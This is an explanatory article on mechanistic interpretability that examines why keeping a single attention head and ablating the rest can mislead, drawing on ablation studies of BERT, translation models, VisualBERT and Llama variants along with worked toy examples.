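# Why removing all but one attention head can mislead

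## Attention heads and the ways of removing them

Attention heads are small units that work in parallel inside a Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. Each head gathers information from other places in the text. To find out what a head does, researchers often switch heads off in a trained model and measure how much worse the model performs. The results can look contradictory, because a head whose removal ruins the full model's performance on a task may do no better than guessing on that task when it is the only head left.

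At first, engineers removed heads largely to make models smaller and faster. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by how its parts work, now use the same operation as a causal test. This second use is more demanding, because engineers only have to know whether the smaller model still works, while researchers want to draw a conclusion about the original model from the behaviour of a damaged one.

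### The residual stream and what a head adds to it

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each position in the text a vector, which is a list of numbers (hundreds in a small model, up to tens of thousands in a large one). Each layer then adds further vectors to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total of the original vector and these additions the residual stream. A typical layer has an attention block, made up of several heads, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

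Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head multiplies the residual stream at position i, x_i, by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each position j by another learned matrix, W_K, to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's width, measures how well the two match. A softmax function turns these match scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to 1. These weights, called the head's attention pattern, determine how much position i takes from each position j. In the models that concern us most, which predict text from left to right, j can only be i or an earlier position.

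What the head takes is a separate matter. A third matrix, W_V, converts the stream at each position into a value vector, and the head averages the value vectors using the attention weights. The result is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, so a last matrix, the output projection W_O, expands it to the full width of the residual stream. Altogether, head h adds this vector at position i:

Att_h(x)_i = W_O^h · Σ_j a_ij^h · W_V^h · x_j

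The best-known kind of attention head is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Port Stanley" and later repeats the word "Port". At the second "Port", the head puts most of its weight on "Stanley", and its value vector and output projection raise the score of "Stanley" as the next token. This match requires the key at "Stanley" to carry the information that "Port" came just before, which an earlier head must have put there. Elhage and colleagues accordingly found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced a less obvious case in one of Anthropic's models, where a head attended to the irrelevant word "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the residual stream at that position, and the later head's keys picked it up.

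A head can therefore affect the answer in two ways, and switching it off disturbs both. Its vector stays in the stream and contributes directly to the final scores, and it also changes what later heads and feed-forward blocks compute. Keng and Sun (2026) make this distinction in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* when they split a model's output scores into contributions from single components, which captures only the direct effect.

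### A layer's attention output is a sum over heads

Programmers do not usually write attention as a set of separate additions. The standard code stacks the short result vectors r_1, r_2, … of all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this comes to the same thing. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block for each head, and ordinary matrix multiplication gives

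[W_O^1  W_O^2  …] · [r_1 ; r_2 ; …] = W_O^1 r_1 + W_O^2 r_2 + …

Each term on the right depends on only one head. The identity also holds in more recent designs, in which several heads share their keys and values to save memory. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) points out that each query head in such a model still has its own term in the sum, and zeroing that head's result removes only that term.

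Because the layer's output is a sum, a switch can go in front of every term. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, whose experiments made head removal a standard method, introduced mask variables ξ_h for the purpose. For a layer with H heads:

attention output = Σ_h ξ_h · Att_h(x),  h = 1, …, H

Head h is intact when its mask ξ_h is 1 and removed when ξ_h is 0. In the intact model, every mask is 1. Setting a mask to 0 deletes that head's term from the sum while the model processes a text, but doesn't change any of the learned matrices. This is usually called ablation. The mask normally applies at every position in the text, which matters because a head can affect the final answer through a vector it added many tokens earlier. In code, the mask has to be applied before the output projection. After that step, every number in the block's output mixes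 contributions from all the heads, as Huang (2026) explains in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*.

ξ_h can also take values between 0 and 1. This is graded scaling, which reduces a head's contribution without removing it. Michel and colleagues also ranked heads by how steeply the model's error changes with ξ_h.

### Leaving one head out and keeping only one

For the third head in a layer of four, the leave-one-out test sets the masks to (1, 1, 0, 1), and the keep-one test sets them to (0, 0, 1, 0). In a layer of two, removing one head is the same as keeping the other. The tests differ more as the number of heads grows. In a layer of sixteen, the leave-one-out test deletes one term of the sum and the keep-one test deletes fifteen.

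The leave-one-out test checks whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it, while the keep-one test checks whether it is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives on that component alone. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the same two criteria as the usual way to evaluate a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly carries out a task. Removing the circuit should degrade performance, and the circuit by itself should reproduce the behaviour. The protein-model study *Retrieval and competition* (2026) tests sufficiency by zeroing every component outside the hypothesised circuit.

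Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Let the margin be the score of the right answer minus the score of its strongest competitor, so that the model answers correctly when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin is −2 without heads A and B, and each head adds 3. The margin is then 4 with both heads and 1 with either one alone, so each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the margin without the two heads is instead −4, it rises to 2 with both but only to −1 with either one alone, so both heads are necessary and neither is sufficient.

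The second case reproduces the puzzle at the start without anything strange happening inside the network. Head A matters but fails alone because the task needs two heads. If real models worked like this, a keep-one test would be good evidence about whether a head is sufficient, though not about whether it is important. But the example assumes that a head is worth 3 whatever happens to the other one. In a real Transformer, the worth of a head's vector depends on what else is in the stream and on how later layers respond to the total.

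It also matters how far the removal extends. Michel and colleagues kept one head in a single layer and left every other layer complete. In BERT, one of the models they tested, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, this removes 11 of the 144 heads. Keeping one head in the whole model removes 143. Keeping one head in each layer, which people sometimes describe in the same words, removes 132. In *Are sixteen heads really better than one?* (2020), a blog post about the paper, Michel cautions that the single-layer test treats each layer in isolation and that removals across the whole model are likely to compound.

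Removing the other heads from one layer affects the surviving head differently from removing them across the whole model. All heads in a layer read the stream as it stood before that layer. If a researcher removes only the other heads in that layer, the surviving head still receives its usual input and, on a given text, adds its usual vector. Any disturbance starts later in the model. Removing heads across the whole model also alters the input to a surviving head above the first layer, so its queries, keys and values change and it may attend to different words. A failure in that test might not reflect the computation that the head performs in the intact model. An induction head, for example, would clearly be affected, because it would lose the earlier head that supplied its keys.

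### What to put in the place of a removed head

A mask of 0 replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, but zero is only one possible replacement. A more general form of the sum gives each head a substitute vector c_h:

attention output = Σ_h [ ξ_h · Att_h(x) + (1 − ξ_h) · c_h ]

Zero ablation sets c_h to a vector of zeros. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a reference dataset. Resample ablation sets it to the head's output on another input.

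A head's output usually has a part that stays much the same from text to text and a part that varies. Zero ablation deletes both. Mean and resample ablation, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, delete the information that varies across the chosen dataset and preserve what is constant in it. Whether a head is "necessary" or "sufficient" therefore depends on the type of ablation, a qualification that papers often omit. Keeping one head and mean-ablating the rest tests whether that head suffices while the others still supply their average outputs, which is a much weaker requirement than sufficing when the others output zeros. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) is unusually careful to treat a large loss under zero ablation as evidence only of necessity "under complete removal".

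Resample ablation is one of a family of methods called activation patching, which copy an internal vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a vector from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the original vector was necessary, while copying a vector from the normal run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A keep-one test resembles the sufficiency test, because it starts with a model whose heads have all been removed, the equivalent of the corrupted run, and puts one head back.

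### Layer normalisation

So far the account has treated the residual stream as plain addition, and up to the point where a component takes its input from the stream, it is. Before that input enters a block, the model rescales it to a standard size. This step is layer normalisation. For a stream vector z it computes

LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − mean(z)) / sd(z) + β

where the mean and standard deviation run over the entries of z, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that early Transformers normalised the output of each block, whereas modern ones normalise the input. Many recent models, Llama 2 among them, use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Leaving aside the learned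 factors, RMSNorm turns (3, −3) into (1, −1), and it turns (30, −30) into (1, −1) as well. The direction of the vector survives and its overall length does not.

The model normalises the stream once more just before it computes its output scores. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) writes those scores as a sum over the outputs of all layers, divided by a single number σ(z) that depends on the whole final stream. The contributions of different heads are therefore additive only while σ(z) stays fixed. Removing a head generally changes σ(z), and so changes the effective size of every remaining vector.

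### Out of distribution, inside the network

In most of machine learning, "out of distribution" describes inputs. For example, Reddit comments are out of distribution for a translation model trained on news articles. Michel and colleagues used a test set of this kind, which they called out-of-domain, to check whether the same heads mattered on familiar and unfamiliar text.

Removing heads also creates unfamiliar vectors inside the network, even when the text is ordinary or comes from the training data. As a model processes natural text, the vectors at any given point in it, called activations, form a kind of cloud. An activation outside that cloud is out of distribution. Later layers learned their weights from activations inside the cloud, and training did not constrain how they respond to others. Huang notes that with zero ablation, the head's output is exactly zero, a value that never occurred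 in training, so part of the measured effect may come from the unfamiliar value and not from losing the head's computation. A model trained with heads randomly switched off would be an exception.

An activation can also be abnormal when each of its parts is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the disc's edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same can happen when a residual stream combines one head's real output with substitutes for the other heads' outputs, even if each substitute is typical by itself.

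A test can be valid even if it puts activations out of distribution. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution harmless when the later computation is insensitive to it. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, a departure v with Wv = 0 does not change the product. They call a departure pernicious when it activates pathways that natural inputs do not, or changes behaviour in ways the experiment does not detect. Such pathways can even produce the result the researcher expected, for the wrong reason. Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim being tested, because one that leaves the model's final answer unchanged may still invalidate a conclusion about an intermediate layer.

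A chance-level score on the keep-one test can therefore have more than one cause, and accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The head may lack something that its neighbours supplied, as in the arithmetic above, in which case the test has measured sufficiency correctly. Or the head may still add a useful vector to the stream, but the later layers may fail to use it because the total they receive is unlike the totals seen in training.

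## Experiments that keep one head and remove the rest

The keep-one test comes from the 2019 paper by Michel and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a Transformer needs all its heads. They removed heads from two trained models by zero ablation, without retraining.

One model, the "large" version of the original Transformer, translates English into French. Its encoder processes the English sentence, and its decoder produces the French one. The model uses attention within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder (encoder-decoder attention). Each of these three types has 6 layers of 16 heads, which makes 288 heads in all. On a test set of news articles, the intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which rates translation quality from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matches a human translation.

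The other model was BERT, in which every position can attend to the whole text, including later words. Michel and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Michel and colleagues first tested the effect of removing one head at a time. In the translator's encoder, this changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for 4 of those 8 the score went up. The largest loss was 0.53 points and the largest gain 0.24. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed individually with little effect. They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". This qualification allows for pairs like heads A and B in the earlier example, where either head can be removed as long as the other remains.

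### One head per layer

If almost any single head can be removed from a layer, one head might be enough. To check, Michel and colleagues ran the single-layer keep-one test on each head in turn. For each layer, they reported the best result among its 12 or 16 heads.

In BERT, keeping only a layer's best head changed accuracy by between −0.96 and +0.10 percentage points, depending on the layer, and none of the 12 changes was statistically significant. In the translator, 15 of the 18 attention layers could be cut from sixteen heads to one with a loss of less than half a BLEU point, and for nine of them the score rose slightly. The exceptions were the first encoder layer (−1.31), the fifth encoder-decoder layer (−1.55) and the last encoder-decoder layer (−13.56), where keeping only the best head reduced the translator's score to about 22.5.

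So the famous claim that some layers need only one head is a claim about the most favourable head in each layer. For BERT, the 2020 article on the study gives some idea of how the others did. It charts the result for every head on its own, and Michel and colleagues single out layers 2, 3 and 10 as the few in which "some heads are sufficient" to match or beat the intact model. By implication, no head in the other nine layers quite managed it, though the best ones came close. (The paper's own figures point to layer 7 instead of layer 3. The best lone head gained 0.05 points in layer 7 and lost 0.14 in layer 3.)

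Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Chop Chop BERT*, repeated the test on VisualBERT, a relative of BERT that answers questions about images. They found that most heads in a layer had about the same effect on accuracy when each was the only one left. At least in that model, the best head was often not much better than the others in its layer.

### Choosing the head after seeing the scores

In a published review for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the 2019 paper by Michel and colleagues, one reviewer praised the experiments but called the one-head finding an "oracle result" because theyチose the best head using the same test set they used to score it. With 16 heads to choose from in each layer, the highest score will be partly luck. The reviewer also complained that the finding concerned one layer at a time.

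In reply, Michel and colleagues chose each layer's best head on one dataset and scored it on another. For the translator, they used the 2013 news test set to choose and the 2014 one to score. For BERT, they used 5,000 training examples to choose and the usual validation set to score. Keeping only the chosen head made no significant difference in half of the translator's layers and in all of BERT's. The reviewer found this "very comforting" and raised the paper's score.

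The answer is more convincing for BERT than for the translator. In nine of BERT's 12 layers, the result was the same as before to two decimal places, presumably because the new procedure picked the same head, although the 0.10-point gain in layer 2 became a 0.02-point loss. Keeping one head now made the translator significantly worse in nine of its 18 layers. It lost 1.96 points in the first encoder layer and 18.89 in the last encoder-decoder layer, although some of the increase may come from the change of test set. "No significant difference" also doesn't mean "no difference", since BERT's 0.96-point loss in layer 9 counted as not significant.

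### Removing heads across the whole model

The paper's own pruning results support the reviewer's other complaint, which is harder to answer. Michel and colleagues used their sensitivity ranking to remove heads from anywhere in the model, least important first, in steps of 10%. The translator could lose up to 20% of its heads and BERT up to 40%, about 58 heads in each case, without noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply beyond that point.

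Leaving one head in every layer would mean removing 94% of the translator's heads and 92% of BERT's, far past the point where performance collapses. BERT tolerated more pruning on other tasks, but only up to 60%, for judging whether a film review is positive. Michel and colleagues say that neither model can work with a single head per layer without retraining or substantial losses. The 2020 article concludes that "in general, multiple heads are better than one".

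Almost any single layer could be reduced to one head with little loss, but doing this in every layer at the same time breaks the model. The most likely reason is that the intact layers compensated for the damaged one. This compensation was weakest for the translation model's encoder-decoder attention. Pruning more than 60% of its heads was catastrophic, while either kind of self-attention could be cut to 20% of its heads with a BLEU score still around 30.

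This spare capacity develops during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German-English translator at different stages of training. In the first two passes through the training data, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the score. Such pruning has a practical use, since removing half of BERT's heads made the model up to 17.5% faster. But the score of one head alone can mislead someone who wants to know what that head does. Heads trained together end up doing unequal shares of the work, and the score reflects that division as well as the head's own computation.

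### Two opposite mistakes

A head can be useful even if its keep-one score is low. When the translator keeps only one of the 16 heads in its last encoder-decoder layer, it scores no higher than about 22.5 BLEU, whichever head is kept. If a low score meant that a head was useless, all 16 would be useless, and removing 15 of them could not have lowered the score by 13.56 points.

A low score can also hide clear differences between layers. Gao and colleagues kept one layer of VisualBERT at a time and removed the other eleven. Accuracy on questions about sports fell to zero whichever layer they kept. But when they removed one layer at a time from the complete model, accuracy on the same questions fell by 5.88% of its original value without layer 4 and hardly changed without layer 12. Huang also stresses that once accuracy reaches its minimum, it can't show any further effect.

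The opposite mistake is to conclude from a high score that the remaining head does the work of the whole layer. Gao and colleagues make this mistake when they say that a lone head that matches the intact layer can "replace" it. The model may score well because it doesn't need this layer's attention for the task. The residual stream still carries the earlier layers' output past the attention block, and the feed-forward blocks and all the other attention layers still run. In that case, any head would score well, including one that adds nothing useful.

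To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to remove every head in the layer, including the last. Suppose a model is 84% accurate both when it is intact and when one layer has only a single head. If accuracy falls to 60% once that head is removed too, the head adds 24 points when the layer's other heads are absent. If accuracy stays at 84%, the head adds nothing, and the perfect keep-one score does not reflect anything it does. Michel and colleagues did not report this test for any layer of either model. Their results therefore establish that most layers can lose all but one head, one layer at a time, but not that the remaining head does anything.

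In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a BERT model of the same size on seven language tasks, including MNLI, and found that disabling all 12 heads in a layer sometimes improved the results. This is some evidence that BERT can do without a layer's attention, although the heads were not fully removed. Each was made to attend equally to every word, so it no longer selected anything but still added the average of its value vectors to the residual stream.

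Gao and colleagues came closer to the missing control when they removed whole layers of VisualBERT. The table gives their results for four combinations of question type and layer. The "nonsensical" questions are about things not in the picture. All figures are changes relative to the intact model's accuracy, and the first column gives the largest change from removing any one head.

| Questions | One head removed | Best lone head kept | Whole layer removed |
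|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical, layer 4 | −5.73% | −0.54% | −41.89% |
| Nonsensical, layer 8 | +0.02% | +0.09% | +0.09% |
| Colour, layer 5 | −0.60% | −5.68% | −14.53% |
| Activity, layer 2 | −3.13% | +0.08% | +4.65% |

On nonsensical questions, keeping only the best head in either layer 4 or layer 8 preserves nearly all the accuracy. Removing each layer entirely shows that VisualBERT doesn't need layer 8 for these questions, so the lone head's good score there isn't evidence that the head is useful. Layer 4 is vital, and a single head might well be doing most of its attention work. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Gao and colleagues removed the layer's feed-forward block along with its heads, and that block may account for some or all of the 41.89%.

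On colour questions, removing any single head from layer 5 lowers the score by no more than 0.60%, but no single head can make up for the loss of the other eleven. On questions about activities, VisualBERT did better without layer 2 than with any single head kept in it. Comparing keep-one scores only with the intact model's score would not show this.

### Keeping a set of heads

Since 2019, researchers have mostly moved from single heads to sets of heads. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for what they call minimum sufficient head circuits in the language model Gemma-9B. Roughly, such a circuit is the smallest set of heads H with the following property: remove all of H from the model, put back any K of its heads, and the model regains at least a fraction ε of the performance at stake. Written out, with M for the full model, B for a baseline with the most important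 layers' heads removed, and S for the score:

S((M \ H) ∪ H′) ≥ S(B) + ε · [S(M) − S(B)],  for every H′ ⊆ H with K heads

Chowdhary and colleagues used K = 10 and ε = 0.25. The condition by itself is too easy to meet, because any ten heads satisfy it. Putting all ten back restores the full model. An additional property they list, that the model does badly without H, makes the definition nontrivial.

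Chowdhary and colleagues start their search by removing the heads of five neighbouring layers at a time, to find the quarter of the layers that matters most. All the heads in those layers become candidates, and the search tests random subsets of them. If the worst subset in a batch fails to reach the threshold, the search drops its heads from the candidates. Otherwise it moves on to smaller subsets, down to subsets of ten. Over 20 runs, judging grammar relied mainly on heads in the first seven layers, while checking sums relied on heads throughout the model. The exact heads in a circuit varied between runs, and Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that several different sets may work equally well.

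"Sufficient" means much less here than in a keep-one test. On the arithmetic task, a yes-or-no task where guessing gives 0.50, the full model scored 0.99, and removing the heads of the important layers lowered the score to 0.55. Heads count as sufficient if they recover a quarter of that loss, which means a score of 0.66. For grammar the threshold is 0.59. The other three quarters of the layers also stay intact, which helps the heads considerably. Chowdhary and colleagues compute the score by compressing Gemma's final vector to at most five dimensions and training a simple classifier on the result, so it measures whether the right answer is recoverable from the vector, not whether Gemma would give it. This method is useful for damaged models because a newly trained classifier can adapt to unfamiliar vectors, while the model's own output step cannot.

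Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, ran a stricter test that keeps only the chosen heads active in the whole model. They wanted to adapt small Llama models to languages with little training data by updating only the heads that matter for a task. On Indonesian text, they identified a circuit for classifying sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. It had about 63 of the 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and about 53 of the 672 in the 3-billion-parameter model. They then measured how much of the full model's accuracy remains when only the circuit is kept (the keep-only score) and how much is lost when only the circuit is removed (the knockout score). For comparison, they repeated both measurements on equally large sets of other heads, some random and some with a relevance score near zero.

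The table gives averages over Indonesian and four related languages, as percentages of the full model's accuracy.

| Model and heads | Keep-only, mean ablation | Knockout, mean ablation | Keep-only, zero ablation | Knockout, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, circuit | 89 | 37 | 57 | 35 |
| 1B, random others | 62 | 14 | 55 | 19 |
| 3B, circuit | 91 | 30 | 64 | 16 |
| 3B, near-zero relevance | 62 | 6 | 70 | 6 |

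Under mean ablation the two tests agree, since keeping only the circuit preserves the most accuracy and removing it lowers accuracy the most. Under zero ablation the keep-only scores become erratic. In the smaller model, the circuit's lead over random heads shrinks from 27 points to 2. In the larger one, heads thought to be unrelated to sentiment preserve more accuracy than the circuit, although removing them lowers accuracy by only 6%. The knockout scores still rank the circuit first in both models, so Nur'aini and colleagues trust them more in this setting.

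That seems right, but the good keep-only scores under mean ablation also need some discounting, because Nur'aini and colleagues trimmed the circuit to its final size using a formula that gave this score 70% of the weight. Zero ablation is closer to an independent test, and under it the circuit does little better than random heads in the smaller model.

Percentages of the full model's accuracy are also easy to misread when that accuracy is low. Before any adaptation, the smaller model answered 73.5% of Indonesian test questions correctly but only 39% of those in Buginese, a language of Sulawesi. With three possible answers, guessing gives 33%, which is 45% of the Indonesian accuracy and 85% of the Buginese. The random heads' keep-only scores under mean ablation were 43% and 88% of the full model's accuracy. The comparison is rough, because these scores come from a different set of examples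 and a slightly different way of reading off the answer. Still, the random heads probably did no better than chance in either language. As in 2019, a run with every head removed would have settled this, but Nur'aini and colleagues do not report one.

Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, built that run into their score. They studied three models that answer questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. With F for the margin between the right answer and the opposite one, averaged over the images, the score for a set of heads H is

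(F with only H active − F with no head active) / (F of the full model − F with no head active)

A score of 0 means that the model performs no better with the heads than without any, and 1 means that they restore its full performance. Removal here means mean ablation.

Stöhr and colleagues ranked the heads by activation patching, then tested what happened when they removed the top-ranked heads and when they kept only those heads. Removing a few heads destroyed at least 90% of the effect, typically 1 of 272 in Gemma3-4B, 7 of 832 in Ministral3-3B and 12 of 1,152 in InternVL3.5-4B. But when they kept only the top-ranked heads, the score stayed at zero for most set sizes and rose above 0.5 only when they kept 71 to 100% of the heads.

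The two tests contrast most clearly here, and the usual technical explanations don't apply, because the margin has no lower limit and the score already subtracts what the model can do without any heads. Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across the model. That may be true, but the score would also be zero if a few heads performed the decisive computation and the test prevented it by disturbing their input or the input to later layers.

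## What removing the other heads does to the input of later layers

A model small enough to calculate by hand shows how a keep-one test can hide what a head contributes. The example is invented. The right answer, y, is +1 or −1, equally often. Four heads each output a single number, and the model answers +1 if their sum s is positive and −1 if it is negative. The heads are

h1 = 3 + y

h2 = −2 + 0.5y

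h3 = −1 + 0.5y

h4 = 0

Each of the first three outputs consists of a fixed offset and a signal that depends on the answer. The offsets add up to zero and the signals add up to 2y, so s = 2y and the intact model is always right.

| Test | s when y = +1 | s when y = −1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| Only h1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Only h2 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 50% |
| Only h3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 50% |
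| Only h4 | 0 | 0 | no answer |
| Without h1 | −2 | −4 | 50% |
| Without h2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Without h3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Without h4 | 2 | −2 | 100% |

On its own, h1 always gives a positive sum, and h2 and h3 always give a negative sum, whatever the correct answer is. Each therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing, even though h1 supplies half of the model's signal. Head h4, the only one that carries no signal, gives no answer, but it would also score 50% if the scoring program broke ties at random.

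The leave-one-out test also misleads. Accuracy drops to 50% without h2 and stays at 100% without h3, though the two heads carry the same signal. Removing h2 leaves an uncancelled offset of 2, which outweighs the remaining signal of 1.5, while removing h3 leaves an offset of only 1.

The answer is nevertheless recoverable from h1 alone. Its output is 4 for one answer and 2 for the other, so moving the model's threshold from 0 to 3 would make h1 right every time. (Replacing the removed heads with their average outputs instead of zeros would do the same job here.)

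The average margin is a better measure in this case, where the margin is y·s and s is the score of +1 minus the score of −1. With h1 alone, the margin is 4 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half, which averages 1. The averages for h2, h3 and h4 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the average margin ranks the heads correctly. Removing each head from the full model also lowers the average margin by exactly these amounts. The offsets cancel because each one raises the margin for one answer as much as it lowers it for the other, but this requires the two answers to be equally common. If +1 were right 70% of the time, the average for h1 would be 2.2 and the average for h2 would be −0.3, which would make a useful head look harmful.

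### How normalisation breaks the ranking

The average margin works here because the model only adds, with no layer normalisation.

Suppose the residual stream at some position has a background part of length 3, from the token itself and earlier layers, and an attention part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Up to a constant factor, RMSNorm divides by this length, so the next block receives a background part of 0.6 and an attention part of 0.8. Removing enough heads to cut the attention part to 1 shrinks the total length to √10, about 3.16. After normalization, the attention part falls to 0.32 and the background part rises to 0.95, even though the background part's length before normalization is still 3. A unit in the next block that switches on when the background part exceeds 0.8 would be off in the intact model but on after the removal.

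The same arithmetic changes the ranking of the four invented heads. If the model has a background of length 3 at right angles to s, the output is s/√(9 + s²) instead of s, and the intact model's average margin becomes 0.55. The table shows the average margin when each head is alone, and how much the average margin falls when only that head is removed.

| Head | Signal | Average margin alone | Loss when removed |
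|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each head is kept alone, h3 now ranks first, ahead of a head with twice its signal, but in the leave-one-out test it ranks last of the three working heads. This happens because s/√(9 + s²) is steep near zero and flattens as s grows. When h1 is alone, its offset of 3 puts it on the flat part of the curve, where the difference between its two outputs almost disappears. h3's smaller offset keeps it on the steep part. The average margin still identifies h4 as the only empty head, which accuracy did not, but the order of the other three depends on their offsets.

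In an intact model this effect can be minor. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) measured how much individual heads add to the scores of particular words. They mention that normalisation makes these contributions vary because the length of the residual stream differs slightly between prompts. Removing fifteen of sixteen heads may change that length much more than switching prompts does.

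### Biased heads in a trained model

The four-head model was invented, but *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a trained model. The model has one layer of 16 heads and no feed-forward block. Given a shuffled string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign, it has to write 4 if there were more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, then an end marker. Models of this size almost always learned the task nearly perfectly. The score of each next token is a constant plus one contribution from every head, so the choice between 4 and 5 depends on the sign of a sum, as in the invented example.

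In the keep-one test, 15 of the 16 heads each scored 50%. Only two of the 120 possible pairs scored above 80%, and the model needed all 16 heads for perfect accuracy. The task itself does not require that many, since Zsámboki and colleagues also built a model by hand that solves it with a single head whose output is one number.

To find out whether the lone heads carried no information or were only biased, they used a second measure, ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the score separates the two groups completely, and 0.5 is chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their order, so this kind of bias doesn't affect the AUC. In the invented example, h1 outputs 4 for one answer and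 2 for the other, which gives an AUC of 1, while h4 always outputs 0, which gives 0.5.

The measure also ignores the size of a signal, so h1 and h2 both get a perfect 1 even though h1 contributes twice as much. It can show that a head's output points in the right direction, but not how much the model relies on that output.

Zsámboki and colleagues calculated the AUC of each head's contribution to the score for 4 and to the score for 5, and used the higher of the two. By this measure, most heads contributed something useful. They also trained a new linear classifier on each head's output to test whether the answer could be recovered from it. The classifier was more than 98% accurate for about half the heads and close to chance for about 40%. In the keep-one test, nearly all the heads had the same accuracy of 50%.

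The same gap appeared with larger groups of heads. With three or four heads, a new classifier could usually separate the classes almost perfectly, and the AUC was nearly as high, but the model's own output step did well only with most of the heads. In repeat runs from three other random starting points, 47 of the 48 lone heads scored 50% and the other scored 56%. In one run, two heads scored 50% each alone and 100% together, which is what two opposite biases would produce. Each repeat used only 16 test strings, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

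Zsámboki and colleagues attribute the way training produces these biases to the end marker. The same heads have to make the model write 4 or 5 after the equals sign and then the end marker. In five runs, 46% of lone heads predicted the end marker with 100% accuracy. A head can therefore look perfect on one part of the task and useless on the other in the same keep-one test. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on plots of the heads' contributions. Training a model without the end marker would test it more directly.

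This experiment removes heads by zero ablation, so it bears directly on the keep-one test. It also isolates the bias, because the model has no later layers that unfamiliar input could disrupt. After the heads, the model only multiplies and adds, yet 15 of the 16 heads still failed when kept alone.

### Heads that reinforce or cancel one another

One head can cancel output from another that varies with the input. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), analysed a two-head model that learns rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". One head predicts 4 after every 1, whether or not a 0 appeared earlier. The other head outputs nothing if a 0 appeared earlier. Otherwise, it outputs the exact negative of the first head's prediction, and the two cancel.

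By itself, the first head would be right whenever a rule applied, but would predict just as confidently when none did. The second head would never predict a right answer, because it only corrects the first head and a keep-one test leaves it nothing to correct. Conerly and colleagues add that in trained models each head usually handles some of the rules, so the work is divided less neatly than in this example.

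*Gated Attention Blocks* describes a model with four heads that had to learn five such rules. Four of the rules each needed only one head, and the model still predicted correctly when the researchers zeroed any of the others. The fifth rule depended on all four heads. A keep-one test would be accurate for the first four rules but miss the fifth. The model had only one layer and no normalisation, so the result for the four rules may not carry over to larger models.

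In both models the heads' outputs interfere like waves, adding up at some tokens (constructive interference) and canceling at others (destructive interference). *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a mainly constructive case. ("OV" refers to a head's output and value matrices.) The right answer depends on a pair of tokens, say 3 and 4, that appear somewhere in the text. One head attends to the 3 and raises the score of every answer that goes with a 3. The other does the same for the 4, so only the answer for the pair gets a boost from both.

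Either head alone would narrow down the options, but often not to a single answer. This differs from the counting model, where many heads had the whole answer but a bias hid it. Here, when several answers are compatible with the token a head attends to, the information needed to choose between them is in the other head. Correcting for bias would not recover it, so a low keep-one score would be fair.

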